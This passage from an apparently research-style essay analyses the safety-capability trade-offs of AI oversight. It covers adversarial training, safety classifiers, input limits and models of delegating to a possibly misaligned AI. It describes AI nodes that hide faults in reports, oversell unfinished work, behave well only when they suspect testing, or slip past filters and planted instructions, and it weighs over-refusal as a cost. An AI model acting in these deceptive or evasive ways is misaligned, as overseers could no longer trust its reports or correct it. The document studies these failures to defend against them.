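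In general, an agent that asks its mentor for help more and more rarely cannot be sure of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible inputs into many thin slices, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one slice from another. If it asks more and more rarely, it never asks about most of the slices and has to guess in them. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but over a long run the wrong guesses make catastrophe nearly certain, even though the mentor could have avoided it completely. To avoid it in such a world, the agent has to keep asking constantly.

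The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour comes from a known family of policies that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn, and if similar inputs call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues state this second condition as

| risk of the right action − risk of the action that was right for a similar input | ≤ L × distance between the inputs

where L is a fixed number. The algorithm follows an ordinary learning method on familiar inputs, which limits how many mistakes it makes, and asks the mentor about inputs that are far from any it has asked about before, which limits how bad each mistake can be. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that also have to do useful work in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

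How often the agent asks depends heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe an input. The table applies the growth rates from the two papers to an agent that handles a million questions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Numbers needed to describe an input | Share of questions sent to the mentor, 2024 algorithm | Share sent to the mentor, 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
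| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

If ten numbers describe each question, the 2025 algorithm would need to receive about 10⁴⁴ questions before the agent could handle 99 percent of them without help. Language models represent a piece of text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, though real texts may vary in far fewer ways. These figures are upper limits, and a real system might ask for help much less often. Plaut and colleagues call the later paper's limits "only barely sublinear" for inputs of many dimensions, and suggest that an agent that started with past examples would not have to cover the whole space by asking.

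A more serious problem for a tree is the condition that similar inputs call for similar actions. In an attack, a tiny change to the input makes an enormous difference to what happens next. The 2025 paper discusses a milder case, in which a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray is harmless and a 3.1-millimetre spot is not. Plaut and colleagues answer that a better description of the X-rays would put the two far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description, but it must be able to measure distances in it, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and they acknowledge that nobody has one. For a brochure with a planted instruction, the detector would have to recognise that a single sentence had moved the brochure a long way from all the others, which would mean it had already found the attack.

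In both approaches, the agent is only as good as the person it asks. Plaut and colleagues treat the mentor's behaviour as fixed in their proofs, so an input can't corrupt the mentor, but in an amplification tree it might. They suggest in their earlier paper that if no one can act as a nearly always safe mentor for some application, it may be better to do without it.

### Why models guess instead of refusing

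A node trained in the usual way is unlikely to refuse often enough on its own. On a test of 100 four-option questions graded right or wrong, a model that knows 60 answers and says "I don't know" to the rest scores 60. A model that knows the same 60 and guesses the rest scores about 70. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, refusing is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Developers who choose models by their test scores will therefore tend to choose the ones that guess.

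*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine, including tests of science, mathematics and software repair, give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark answers from 1 to 10. Its marking scheme suggests that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with some invented facts. The paper argues that adding a few special tests for invented facts won't change much while the main tests reward guessing.

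Human judges add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people comparing a model's answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. A reward model, which learns to predict these preferences so that it can score answers in training, learns the same bias, and the language model then learns to make up detailed answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for an error in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90 percent confident, because a mistake loses 9 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A wrong answer is 10 points worse than a right one and a refusal is 1 point worse, which is Chow's rule with a ratio of 1 to 10. Under this scoring, the model that refuses 40 questions gets 60 points, while the one that guesses gets about −200. Because the threshold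 is in the instructions, evaluators can test the same model at several thresholds to see whether it adjusts how often it answers. Over-refusal also becomes visible, since a model that says "I don't know" to nearly everything will score close to zero at every threshold.

Whoever trains a tree can set the scoring without waiting for public benchmarks to change. In distillation, H's question marks have to stay in the training data, or X never sees an example of refusing. In reinforcement learning, the overseer has to score a refusal above a wrong answer, because if both get zero, X learns to guess. But if refusals score too high, X can collect a steady reward by refusing anything difficult.

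A node can also express doubt without refusing to answer. Kalai and colleagues mention leaving out uncertain details, as in "sometime in autumn" instead of an exact date, and asking a question back. A tree should lose much less from these than from a refusal. A node that reports that a cable car costs "between two and five times as much as a bus lane" gives H useful information, and H may not need a better figure if the design would be too expensive at either end of the range.

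None of these scoring rules helps a node that doesn't know it has misunderstood the question. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their analysis. They give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a good answer about mobile phones. Nothing in the question shows that the answer is wrong. A node that sees only a fragment is often in this position, and no threshold will stop it from answering.

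## Can malign failures be excluded without adding benign ones?

Small inputs, limited search and refusals reduce ability because they apply to everything a node does, including the many questions where nothing could go badly wrong. Christiano hoped to avoid most of this loss by aiming caution only at catastrophes. When another researcher argued for strong trade-offs between safety and performance, he agreed that this was plausible, and obvious for safety in the everyday sense of preventing explosions. But he was concerned with failures in which a system ends up controlling a large share of all resources, and he thought it less obvious that preventing these required a large trade-off. He wanted to know whether building an aligned system takes 1,000 percent, 10 percent or 0.1 percent more work.

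Excluding only malign failures leaves most honest errors in place. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a summary that includes Christiano's comments on a draft, gives the example of an AI painting a wall. It might choose a slightly wrong blue, knock down the house by accident, or paint the wall perfectly and plant a bomb. The draft said the scheme should prevent all catastrophic mistakes, but Christiano corrected this to only intentional catastrophic actions, which include the bomb but not the accident. To prevent accidents, he suggested making the system more competent or not using it where a failure would be catastrophic, as one would with a well-meaning human assistant.

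### The best policy that never causes a catastrophe

In May 2016 Christiano proposed a mathematical model called learning with catastrophes. An agent works through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. A catastrophe is an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. A single catastrophic transcript in real use counts as total failure.

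During training, developers can consult an oracle, a judge that reads a transcript and decides whether it is catastrophic, but in real use there is no time to do so. The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the world. A human tester could be the oracle for a weak system, but a powerful system's harmful actions might look inoffensive to a person. Christiano therefore wanted the oracle to be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the agent.

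Learning algorithms usually aim to earn as much reward as the best policy in some class. Christiano weakened this slightly, so that the agent only has to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. The unavoidable cost of caution is then

cost = reward of the best policy − reward of the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision

Honest errors don't affect this difference. A node that prices a cable car like a bus lane earns less reward and can learn to do better, but the oracle should reject a transcript in which a node hides a fault to bring more machinery under AI control. The difference is zero if the best plans for the city involve no catastrophic decisions, and large only if the job can't be done well without coming close to one.

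Rohin Shah questioned the assumption that some policies avoid catastrophe in every possible world. If the oracle judged only outcomes, no policy would qualify, because some possible world would produce a catastrophic outcome whatever the agent did. Christiano's definition partly avoids this problem. It counts a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could expect it to cope with them. Shah replied that the oracle then has to decide which catastrophes the agent could have foreseen, and that the goal is robust corrigibility rather than preventing every catastrophe. This weaker goal also leaves the agent more effort for its task, since preventing every catastrophe would require it to spend much of its effort predicting disasters and preparing for them.

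### Average performance and worst-case behaviour

To apply this to a tree, Christiano asked for two guarantees. The performance guarantee is that the model does well on average on the questions it gets. Amplification and distillation are meant to provide this, and they only need calls to copies of the model to go well on average. The control guarantee is that the model never works against its overseer on any input, however unusual.

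Good average scores don't provide the control guarantee. Suppose a model answers N questions in training and 10N after release, and gives a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N). It has about a 90 percent chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training, and about a 63 percent chance of giving at least one after release.

Christiano planned to use the performance guarantee to obtain the control guarantee. The amplified overseer would spend about half its effort judging ordinary answers and half checking the current model, roughly by trying to find an input on which the model would behave malignly. He acknowledged that literally asking for such an input wouldn't work and that finding a request that does was an open research goal. An overseer that makes many honest errors could still find these inputs, because it can try repeatedly. If each independent attempt finds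 an existing weakness one time in ten, 50 attempts will all miss it only about one time in 200.

One reader pointed out that an overseer could do well on average and still fail on the one model that mattered. Christiano replied that the overseer would repeatedly get the same task about the current model, so failing on that model would lower the overseer's average. The reader then asked how it helped to know that the model was benign at most steps of training. Christiano suggested freezing a version that seemed sound and checking it for much longer. He also expected every model to have some random chance of malign behaviour on any input, which voting or something similar would have to deal with. He thought the whole approach would fail if the overseer couldn't do the search even on average.

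### Leaving a wide margin

How much ability a model loses to the control guarantee depends on how hard the guarantee is to satisfy. Yudkowsky compared satisfying it to handling adversarial examples, which are images that look normal but make a classifier give absurd labels. Christiano guessed that labeling every altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than labeling most of them correctly. But he didn't think avoiding catastrophes required such precision, because a model can stay far away from catastrophic actions, while an image classifier has to follow a complicated boundary between cats and dogs. By catastrophes, he meant failures that people could never recover from, even if they happened in the lab.

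In the transit tree, a node can compare two bus plans without switching off its monitoring or changing the data that H sees. A rule that forbade these actions and anything close to them would also exclude a few harmless actions, such as deleting a full log file, but few useful plans depend on those.

The claim that malign failures can be excluded without adding benign ones has two premises. The first is that doing a task while leaving a wide margin around catastrophe is not much harder than doing the task at all; if it is much harder, safe models will be weak. The second is that training can distinguish models that leave this margin from models that would fail catastrophically in some rare case, since otherwise nobody would know which models are safe.

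A critic in the same discussion thought the margin was incompatible with using AI for big things, such as preventing nuclear war. If the AI's picture of the world is wrong, many of the small decisions in such a task go wrong together, which voting can't fix, and avoiding catastrophe can't be separated from the rest of its reasoning. The critic also wrote out what the two guarantees would have a model maximize:

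score = average performance on typical inputs − worst penalty for catastrophe on any input

Usefulness often depends on how individual decisions combine, not on their average quality. One wrong character can ruin a program, while a second does little further harm. Two copies of a model that have to meet need to choose the same place, even if it isn't the best one.

Christiano replied that the penalty was meant to rule out only one class of failures, so ordinary failures of coordination and programming remain. He said the overseer has to handle those, for instance by heavily penalizing the first mistake in a program, and that anyone who trains an AI by feedback faces much the same difficulty. The critic's first objection is stronger, because a system that manages a nuclear crisis has to decide about irreversible actions and so can't stay far away from them.

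### Searching for failures before they happen

Even if a wide margin requires little sacrifice, someone has to check whether a model leaves one. The obvious method is adversarial training, in which a second system, the adversary, looks for inputs that make the model fail. Christiano described it as a game in which the adversary chooses what the model sees, the model responds, and the adversary wins if an oracle judges the transcript catastrophic. Before each real episode, the adversary must lose N games in a row. If it wins one, the model trains on that transcript and the games start again.

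This provably works for a competent learner if the search is exhaustive, but an exhaustive search takes exponentially long. Christiano illustrated the limits of a practical search with a model whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A thousand times more computation would then find only about ten more failures. The world is much more complex than any training process, so the model would probably fail in ways the adversary had missed.

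Developers can strengthen the adversary by amplifying it or by showing it the model's internal workings. They can also count worrying reasoning as a catastrophe, even if no harmful action follows, or let the adversary directly change some of the model's internal computation. These last two methods can bring back benign failures. If the definition of catastrophe is too broad, nodes may learn to avoid harmless work, such as suggesting any change to the signalling software. An adversary with too much control can make even a sound model fail, and training then penalizes the model for states that no real input would cause.

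Christiano thought developers had a better chance of finding malign failures than benign ones by looking inside a model. A malign failure takes skill, and training can only build skill in parts of the model that are active on the training data, where developers can examine them. An honest error, however, may come from a part that training hardly ever used. He imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans may seem to solve the problems faithfully, but by examining their thoughts, the aliens might find that they work only because they believe they will die otherwise.

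He also saw a danger in training away whatever failures the developers found. Repeating this many times might remove the failures they can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thought developers should treat such a discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they were very confident in their methods.

Shah doubted that adversarial training could give a strong assurance. The adversary would have to find every way the model could fail, since one missed failure could cause a catastrophe, and it would be hard to know whether it had found them all. He also doubted verification, which tries to prove that no input causes a catastrophe, because nobody can write down exactly what to prove. Developers could use the overseer's judgments in place of a written definition, but Shah expected this to take far more queries than training the model.

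Christiano replied that the overhead of verification depends on what the developers want to prove. If nearly any model has the property, or would have it after a small change, and the task uses almost all the model's capacity, verification might add little. Shah agreed that his own point was not a clear obstruction. Neither showed that "never works against its overseer" is a property of this kind. Christiano considered worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might be impossible.

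In 2022 Redwood Research tested adversarial training on a mild substitute for a catastrophe. A language model had to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with one sentence in which no character got injured. A classifier scored each continuation, and the system discarded it unless the classifier was very confident that it contained no injury. Contractors then looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained the classifier on those examples.

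With a very strict threshold, the share of continuations with an injury fell about 800-fold, from about 2.4 percent to 0.003 percent, which is close to the limit of what the researchers could measure. Human raters did not find the filtered sentences significantly worse than unfiltered ones. This is good evidence that a wide margin can come with little loss of quality.

The evidence for the other premise is weaker. The classifier had already reached the 0.003 percent rate before adversarial training, and the training made no difference on ordinary stories. It did make deliberate attacks harder. Contractors using the best search tool took 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. But at that pace an attacker will still find many failures.

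The strict threshold had little downside partly because a story can continue in thousands of harmless ways, so the system can discard a sentence and try another. But a node reporting on a bridge may have only one true answer. If that answer is that the bridge will collapse and kill people, a filter that rejects everything resembling an injury would block the most important sentence in the report.

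### Screening inputs instead of shrinking them

A filter can also protect the messages that pass between nodes, as in filtered HCH, Hubinger's alternative to a low-bandwidth overseer. Nodes exchange messages of ordinary length, and the filter removes those that might corrupt the reader. The engineer in the tree could then read the whole brochure and notice that a junction will jam. Nodes might still work from short excerpts, which help with long documents, but security would no longer depend on them.

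The drawback is then that the screen blocks some harmless messages by mistake. If it wrongly blocks one question in 1,000, it blocks about 89 of the 88,573 questions in the ten-level transit tree, and blocking a question near the top also removes every question below it. This loss is much smaller than the loss from giving every node a ten-word limit, but it still leaves missing answers, which need the same care as any other refusal.

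The screen also has to read the dangerous messages. If it is another copy of X, whatever corrupts the node might corrupt the screen too. But the damage would be smaller, because a screen that can only pass or block a message can't write a threat or a persuasive argument of its own. A different model trained only for screening might have different weaknesses from the nodes.

Saunders suggested similar checks on a model's proposed answers. An automatic check could discard any answer outside a class people had defined as safe, a sceptical human judge could discard whatever they didn't understand, and a model that imitates the judge could discard anything unlike its training examples. He had no detailed plan and said the idea might fail in some obvious way. The last two checks would also discard good answers that are unfamiliar or hard to explain. Such answers are much of what the other precautions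 lose.

Hubinger faced the same problem when he proposed that an amplified overseer should inspect each new model for attacks. Another researcher asked how the overseer could catch every attack without raising so many false alarms that the system became uncompetitive. Hubinger called this the hard part and said it was still very much an open question.

### What narrow safeguards have cost in practice

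The best measurements of a narrow filter's drawbacks come from Anthropic's work on stopping people from getting dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons, from its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers*, which Anthropic published in early 2025, describes one model that screens users' requests and another that screens Claude's answers as Claude writes them. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates many examples of each kind to train the classifiers. The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones because they teach the classifiers to allow questions about topics like household chemistry.

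In a test of prototype classifiers, outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computation to be practical. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated attacks. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Refusals of real user traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and running the model took 23.7 percent more computation.

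*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, reports smaller drawbacks. A check that needs little computation runs on every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. This used one fortieth of the computation needed to run a strong classifier on everything, and Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1 percent. The system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The two papers tested their systems differently, so this one has no figure directly comparable to the first paper's 4.4 percent.

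If a tree needs answers from all 50 of its nodes, a 2 percent refusal rate per node stops 64 percent of trees. Extra refusals at 0.38 percent per node would stop about 17 percent, and at 0.05 percent about 2.5 percent. Real losses would also depend on the subject. The transit tree would rarely ask anything close to weapons, while a tree working on vaccines or pesticides often would, and honest questions from such a tree would make up more of the refusals.

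These classifiers guard against people who misuse a model. Christiano counts such misuse as a benign failure, so the classifiers reduce one kind of benign failure while slightly increasing another. They were not built to detect a malign model with an aim of its own, and the tests did not measure whether they could.

The results carry over fairly well to filtered HCH, since a contractor who plants an instruction in a brochure is also an outsider attacking a model. They also support the claim that a wide margin around a well-defined category can have only small side effects, and that further engineering can reduce them. But a success rate of 4.4 percent is far from a worst-case guarantee, since an attacker with 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

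Malign behaviour is also much harder to define than a forbidden subject. The copy of X that leaves the signalling fault out of its risk report writes nothing that a constitution could forbid, and every sentence in the report may be true. A malign model could also shape its answers to pass the filter, whereas the models in Anthropic's tests had no known aim of getting past it. Finally, testers can recognise a weapon recipe and so count how often an attack succeeds, but to count how often a model hides faults, they would already have to know about the faults.

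## How many benign failures is it worth accepting?

Nobody can count how often a model hides faults, but whoever runs a tree still has to decide how cautious to make it. One way to decide is to compare costs. Suppose a tree does a million tasks and has 10 malign failures and 50,000 benign ones, a benign rate of 5 percent. A precaution cuts the malign failures to 1 and raises the benign ones to 80,000, or 8 percent. It prevents 9 malign failures at the price of 30,000 benign ones, so it pays only if

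cost of a malign failure / cost of a benign failure > 30,000 / 9 ≈ 3,300

If a typical benign failure costs a planner $1,000 to fix, the precaution is worthwhile when a malign failure would cost more than about $3.3 million. A malign failure in a city's transit system could easily cost more than that, and the permanent loss of control that worries Christiano would be far worse.

The ratio can also be too high for the tree to be worth running. Suppose a benign failure does no harm beyond the loss of a success. With the precaution, the tree completes about 920,000 tasks and has one malign failure, so it does more harm than good if a malign failure is worse than losing about 920,000 successes. Without the precaution, the threshold is about 95,000. Between the two figures, the tree is worth running only if the city takes the precaution and accepts the extra benign failures.

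### Why the break-even point is fragile

The benign rates are easy to measure, since 10,000 tasks with known answers would give each of them to within about half a percentage point. The malign rate is hard to measure, because confirming even that it is below 10 in a million would take about 300,000 tasks without a malign failure. The break-even ratio depends on that rate. If the precaution cuts malign failures tenfold, the ratio falls to about 330 if they started at 100 in a million and rises to about 33,000 if they started at 1 in a million.

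If a model behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested, a count of its failures would be useless. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that researchers should model evaluations as games, borrowing from the economics of monitoring, but that evaluating AI may differ enough from other testing to need its own theory.

People who know current systems well don't agree on the rate either. The forum post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that many people, especially employees of AI companies, believe today's systems really try to do what they are supposed to do. The post disagrees, because on hard tasks the systems oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. This could be called sloppiness, which is benign, or a competent effort to look good, which is closer to malign. If 1 percent of tasks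 failed this way, all of those failures counted as malign, and the precaution still cut them tenfold, the break-even ratio would be about 3 instead of 3,300.

Some benign failures are also irreversible. Suppose one in 10,000 of the extra benign failures is as bad as a malign one. The precaution then prevents 9 disasters and causes 3, so the break-even ratio rises to about 5,000. At three in 10,000, it causes as many disasters as it prevents and can't be justified, however much worse a malign failure is than an ordinary benign one.

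The kind of benign failure a precaution adds therefore matters. H can see when a node refuses a question and ask someone else, which is why Chow's rule can assign refusals a modest fixed penalty. But if a node misreads a fragment, H sees an ordinary answer and may build on it. Three extra percentage points of refusals probably do much less harm than three extra points of unnoticed errors.

### Delegating to a friend or a foe

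An alternative is to compare the best and worst cases without estimating a malign rate, as the economists Fudenberg and Liang (2026) do in *Friend or Foe*. Their main example is a medical treatment that helps some patients and harms others. Treating a patient who benefits is worth +1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating a patient is worth 0.

The designer, who decides how to use the AI, knows what share of each group of patients would benefit. The AI can also use other information, such as scans or genetic markers, but the designer doesn't know how that information relates to the outcome. An aligned AI tries to maximize the designer's payoff and a misaligned one tries to minimize it, and the designer can't tell which one is making the choices.

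The designer can fix the treatment rate, setting how many patients in each group get the treatment while the AI chooses which ones. This suits cases where checking each decision is hard but counting decisions is easy. The designer can also limit the AI's inputs. Fudenberg and Liang express this limit as a range that must contain a patient's chance of success given anything the AI may see. With a range of 0 to 100 percent, the inputs might reveal exactly who will benefit, while a range containing only the group's average means they reveal nothing about which patients will benefit.

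In the best case, the AI is aligned and the unknown link between inputs and outcomes is as favourable as the range allows. In the worst case, the AI is misaligned and the link is as unfavourable as possible. The designer maximizes

η × (worst-case payoff) + (1 − η) × (best-case payoff)

where η, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst case. It describes how cautious the designer is and isn't an estimate of how likely misalignment is, though for a rough comparison it can be read that way.

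Fudenberg and Liang prove that if the inputs are unlimited, controlling the treatment rate can't improve the trade-off, and every unit of best-case gain adds a unit of worst-case loss. In that case, a designer should ignore the AI if η is above one half and give it as much scope as possible if η is below one half.

### A treatment that works half the time

If 6 of 12 patients would benefit from treatment, then with unlimited inputs and a treatment rate of one half, an aligned AI treats exactly those 6 and a misaligned AI treats the other 6. The payoff per patient in the group is +0.5 with the aligned AI and −0.5 with the misaligned one. Lowering the rate to one quarter changes these payoffs to +0.25 and −0.25, which reduces the risk, but the possible gain still only equals the possible loss.

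Now suppose the designer allows only inputs that put each patient's chance of success between 25 and 100 percent. At best, the inputs can then pick out 4 of the 6 patients who would benefit. The other 2 stay mixed in with the 6 who wouldn't, in a pool of 8 where one patient in four would benefit. Fudenberg and Liang's formula for the best treatment rate gives

(average − lowest) / (highest − lowest) = (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 1/3

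so the AI treats 4 patients. An aligned AI treats the 4 it can identify, for a payoff of 4/12, or +0.33. A misaligned AI has to choose from the pool, where on average 1 of its 4 patients benefits and 3 don't, for a payoff of −2/12, or −0.17. Relying on the AI pays if (1 − η) × 0.33 exceeds η × 0.17, which is true for any η below two thirds. With unlimited inputs the limit was one half.

Of 12 patients, 2 who would have benefited now go untreated even when the AI is aligned. The designer deliberately accepts these benign failures, which reduce the best-case gain by a third, in exchange for reducing the worst-case loss by two thirds.

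A one-sided limit works better than a two-sided one. If the range ran from 25 to 75 percent, the formula would give a treatment rate of one half and payoffs of +0.25 and −0.25, so the designer would give up half of the gain and still face a one-to-one trade-off. Hiding only information about who won't benefit constrains a misaligned AI more than an aligned one, because the misaligned AI needs to identify those people while the aligned AI needs to identify who will benefit. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this design is best for groups in which fewer than half would benefit. If more than half would benefit, the designer's default is to treat everyone and the AI picks out the exceptions, so the limit should be on the other side. At exactly half, a limit on either side works equally well.

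The paper's example has a success rate of 4/9 and a designer with η = 5/8. With unlimited inputs and a treatment rate of 4/9, the weighted payoff is −1/9, so treating nobody would be better for this designer. If every input must leave the chance of success at one third or higher and the AI treats one patient in six, the best case is +1/6, the worst is −1/18, and the weighted payoff is a small gain of 1/36.

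The 25 percent floor in the 12-patient example is the best choice only for a designer with η = 4/9. More cautious designers should set it higher. For a group in which half would benefit, Fudenberg and Liang's formulas give these designs:

| Weight on the worst case (η) | Lowest chance of success an input may reveal | Share of patients treated | Best-case payoff | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
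| 1/4 or less | 0% | 50% | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4/9 | 25% | 33% | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 2/3 | 39% | 18% | +0.18 | −0.04 |
| 9/10 | 47% | 5% | +0.05 | −0.003 |

In this group, some design makes relying on the AI worthwhile for every η below 1. But at η = 9/10, even an aligned AI delivers only about a tenth of what it could, because the inputs give it almost no information and it treats hardly anyone.

In the top row, a designer who thinks the chance of misalignment is 1 in 100,000, and who reads η as that chance, should not limit the inputs at all. This is because a malign choice in this model does no more harm than an honest mistake. At worst, a misaligned AI treats the wrong patients, up to a fixed number, and each one counts as −1, just as an error would. Fudenberg and Liang also allow a wrong treatment to do more harm than a right one does good, but the extra harm is the same whether the choice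 was malicious or mistaken. The break-even calculation instead assumed that one malign failure may do as much harm as thousands of benign ones. Fudenberg and Liang's model is therefore a better guide to what kind of information to restrict than to how much caution is justified.

### Where to rely on the AI

The model also shows which decisions to hand over. In another of their examples, the treatment would help 4/9 of patients aged 18 to 39, 7/10 of those aged 40 to 75 and 1/10 of those over 75. If p is the share who would benefit, it pays to rely on the AI for a group only if

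η < 1 / (1 + 2 × |p − ½|)

This gives limits of 0.90 for the youngest group, 0.71 for the middle group and 0.56 for the oldest. As designers become more cautious, they should stop relying on the AI for the oldest patients first and the youngest last.

The limit is highest when about half the patients in a group benefit, because input limits protect best there. The floor on a patient's chance of benefiting can't be higher than the group's average. In a group where one patient in ten benefits, a misaligned AI can therefore always find patients whose chance is 10 percent or less. When about half benefit, the designer can set the floor high enough that even the patients least likely to benefit have nearly a 50 percent chance.

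Fudenberg and Liang's rule doesn't conflict with the advice that a node should refuse when it is unsure, because their rule depends on how unsure the designer would be without the AI, while refusal depends on how unsure the node is. H gains most from a copy's opinion when the two transit designs look about equal to H and the copy has good evidence. If H already has strong grounds for preferring one design, a report that overturns that preference can help less and do more damage.

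### Capping advice instead of refusing it

A person can also hear the AI's advice and decide how far to follow it. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study someone who has their own evidence and an adviser who reports truthfully with a known probability and may otherwise send any message. The person chooses the rule that does best when that message is the most harmful one possible.

The best rule takes moderate reports at face value and replaces extreme ones with the nearest value inside a "trust region". A report of 99 percent might count as 76 percent. A misaligned adviser does the most damage through extreme claims, so the rule limits how far any single message can move the decision.

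In their medical example, a doctor decides whether a patient needs more tests after seeing an AI's estimate that the patient is sick. Missing a sick patient and testing a healthy one are equally bad, and both the doctor's estimate and the AI's are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. Their formula gives these trust regions:

| Chance that the AI is aligned | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
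|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |
| 99.999% | 0.3% to 99.7% |

Suppose the AI is aligned with 90 percent probability and reports a 99 percent chance of illness, while the doctor's own evidence points to 10 percent. A doctor who fully trusted the AI would combine the two into a 92 percent chance and order the test. Under the cap, the combined chance is only 26 percent, and the doctor doesn't order it. If the AI was honest, skipping the test is very probably a benign failure. But the cap matters only when the AI is nearly certain and the doctor's evidence points strongly the other way, so it does much less harm than ignoring the AI would.

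The last row is encouraging for trees. If the chance of a malign answer really were 1 in 100,000, a cap at 99.7 percent would be enough in this example and would almost never change a decision. But as in Fudenberg and Liang's model, a malign answer can only cause an ordinary wrong decision. The example leaves out threats and planted arguments that corrupt the reader, because it assumes the doctor always reasons correctly.

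A 50 percent chance of alignment is the minimum for yes-or-no questions, but questions with more possible answers can need less. Suppose one of ten transit designs is best, and an adviser who knows the best design tells the truth only 20 percent of the time. Even if the adviser otherwise names a wrong design at random, its recommendation is right 20 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a blind guess. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the minimum can be as low as one divided by the number of possible states of the world.

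Comparing the two models also shows that limiting the number of actions an AI can take loses very little when the designer knows roughly how many should happen. Suppose one patient in ten would benefit from treatment, the AI knows exactly who, and the designer has no other evidence about individual patients. If the designer follows every recommendation, the average payoff per patient is +0.1 with an aligned AI and −0.9 with a misaligned one that treats everyone else. Under Dworczak and Smolin's rule, the designer should then ignore the AI unless it is aligned with at least 90 percent probability. If the designer lets the AI treat only one patient in ten, the worst case shrinks to −0.1 and the required probability falls to 50 percent. The limit doesn't reduce the payoff from an aligned AI, because it would have treated one in ten anyway.

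### Accuracy against alignment

Few real advisers share all of a person's aims or oppose them all, and an adviser whose aims differ slightly may still know more than the person asking. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) weigh an agent's alignment against its accuracy and its reach (the options it can use). They find that trusting an agent with every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, but trusting it with one kind of decision may not.

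In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get 0. Opening it every time earns her 2 on average. Bob can look into another box and rule out one of the three values before he chooses for her, but his own payoff from opening her box is hers plus 4 or minus 3, again with equal probability. If he shared her aims, his extra information would raise her average by 0.33, to 2.33. His different aims lower that by 0.42, to 1.92, so Alice does slightly better choosing for herself.

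This is a reasonable picture of an adviser with mildly different goals, but the comparison is harder when the agent has more options. Herrmann and colleagues note that even an agent who tries to minimize Alice's payoff can be worth using if the worst of the agent's options beats the best of hers. But an agent with more options may also have much worse ones. Someone can check every action on a weak system's short list of permitted actions, but a very capable system's most harmful option may be one that nobody has thought of, in which case the expected loss has no reliable upper limit.

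### What a tree adds

Neither Fudenberg and Liang nor Dworczak and Smolin model a tree. In *Friend or Foe*, the payoffs from separate groups add up, so a designer can rely on the AI for one group and not for another. In a tree, the answer about maintenance costs becomes part of the question about which design to build, and one corrupted report can spoil a comparison even if the other reports are sound. Copies of the same model are also likely to be all aligned or all misaligned.

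The designer in *Friend or Foe* also controls what every input can reveal. In a tree, nodes write the inputs for other nodes, so a malign node's message can include information that the limit was meant to remove. Someone would have to enforce the limit on every message. Dworczak and Smolin suggest something similar for AI systems built from several parts, with a layer between the parts that applies the cap to each message before passing it on. Applying a cap is easy for a number such as a probability of illness and hard for a page of argument about a tram line. A low-bandwidth overseer does limit every message, but its limit isn't one-sided, because it is meant to keep attacks out, not to keep a malign node from getting information it could misuse.

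Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that they let the designer choose the input range freely and don't show which real inputs would produce it. Finding an input that identifies most of the good transit designs but not the bad ones might be harder than judging the designs. They also leave out repeated decisions, in which a designer could learn about the AI from results but would risk harm while learning.

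*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) analyses repeated games of this kind, in which a simulator can test an agent several times before a real decision and the agent can't tell the tests from the real decision. If an agent misbehaves with a fixed probability in each test, its chance of going unnoticed falls exponentially with the number of tests. Testing can also lead a misaligned agent to behave well most of the time, because any decision might be a test. But an agent that misbehaves one time in 100,000 would still pass 1,000 tests 99 percent of the time, and a capable model may be able to tell a simulation from a real setting. Herrmann and colleagues likewise suggest learning by trial when to delegate, but warn that this works less well as the stakes rise.

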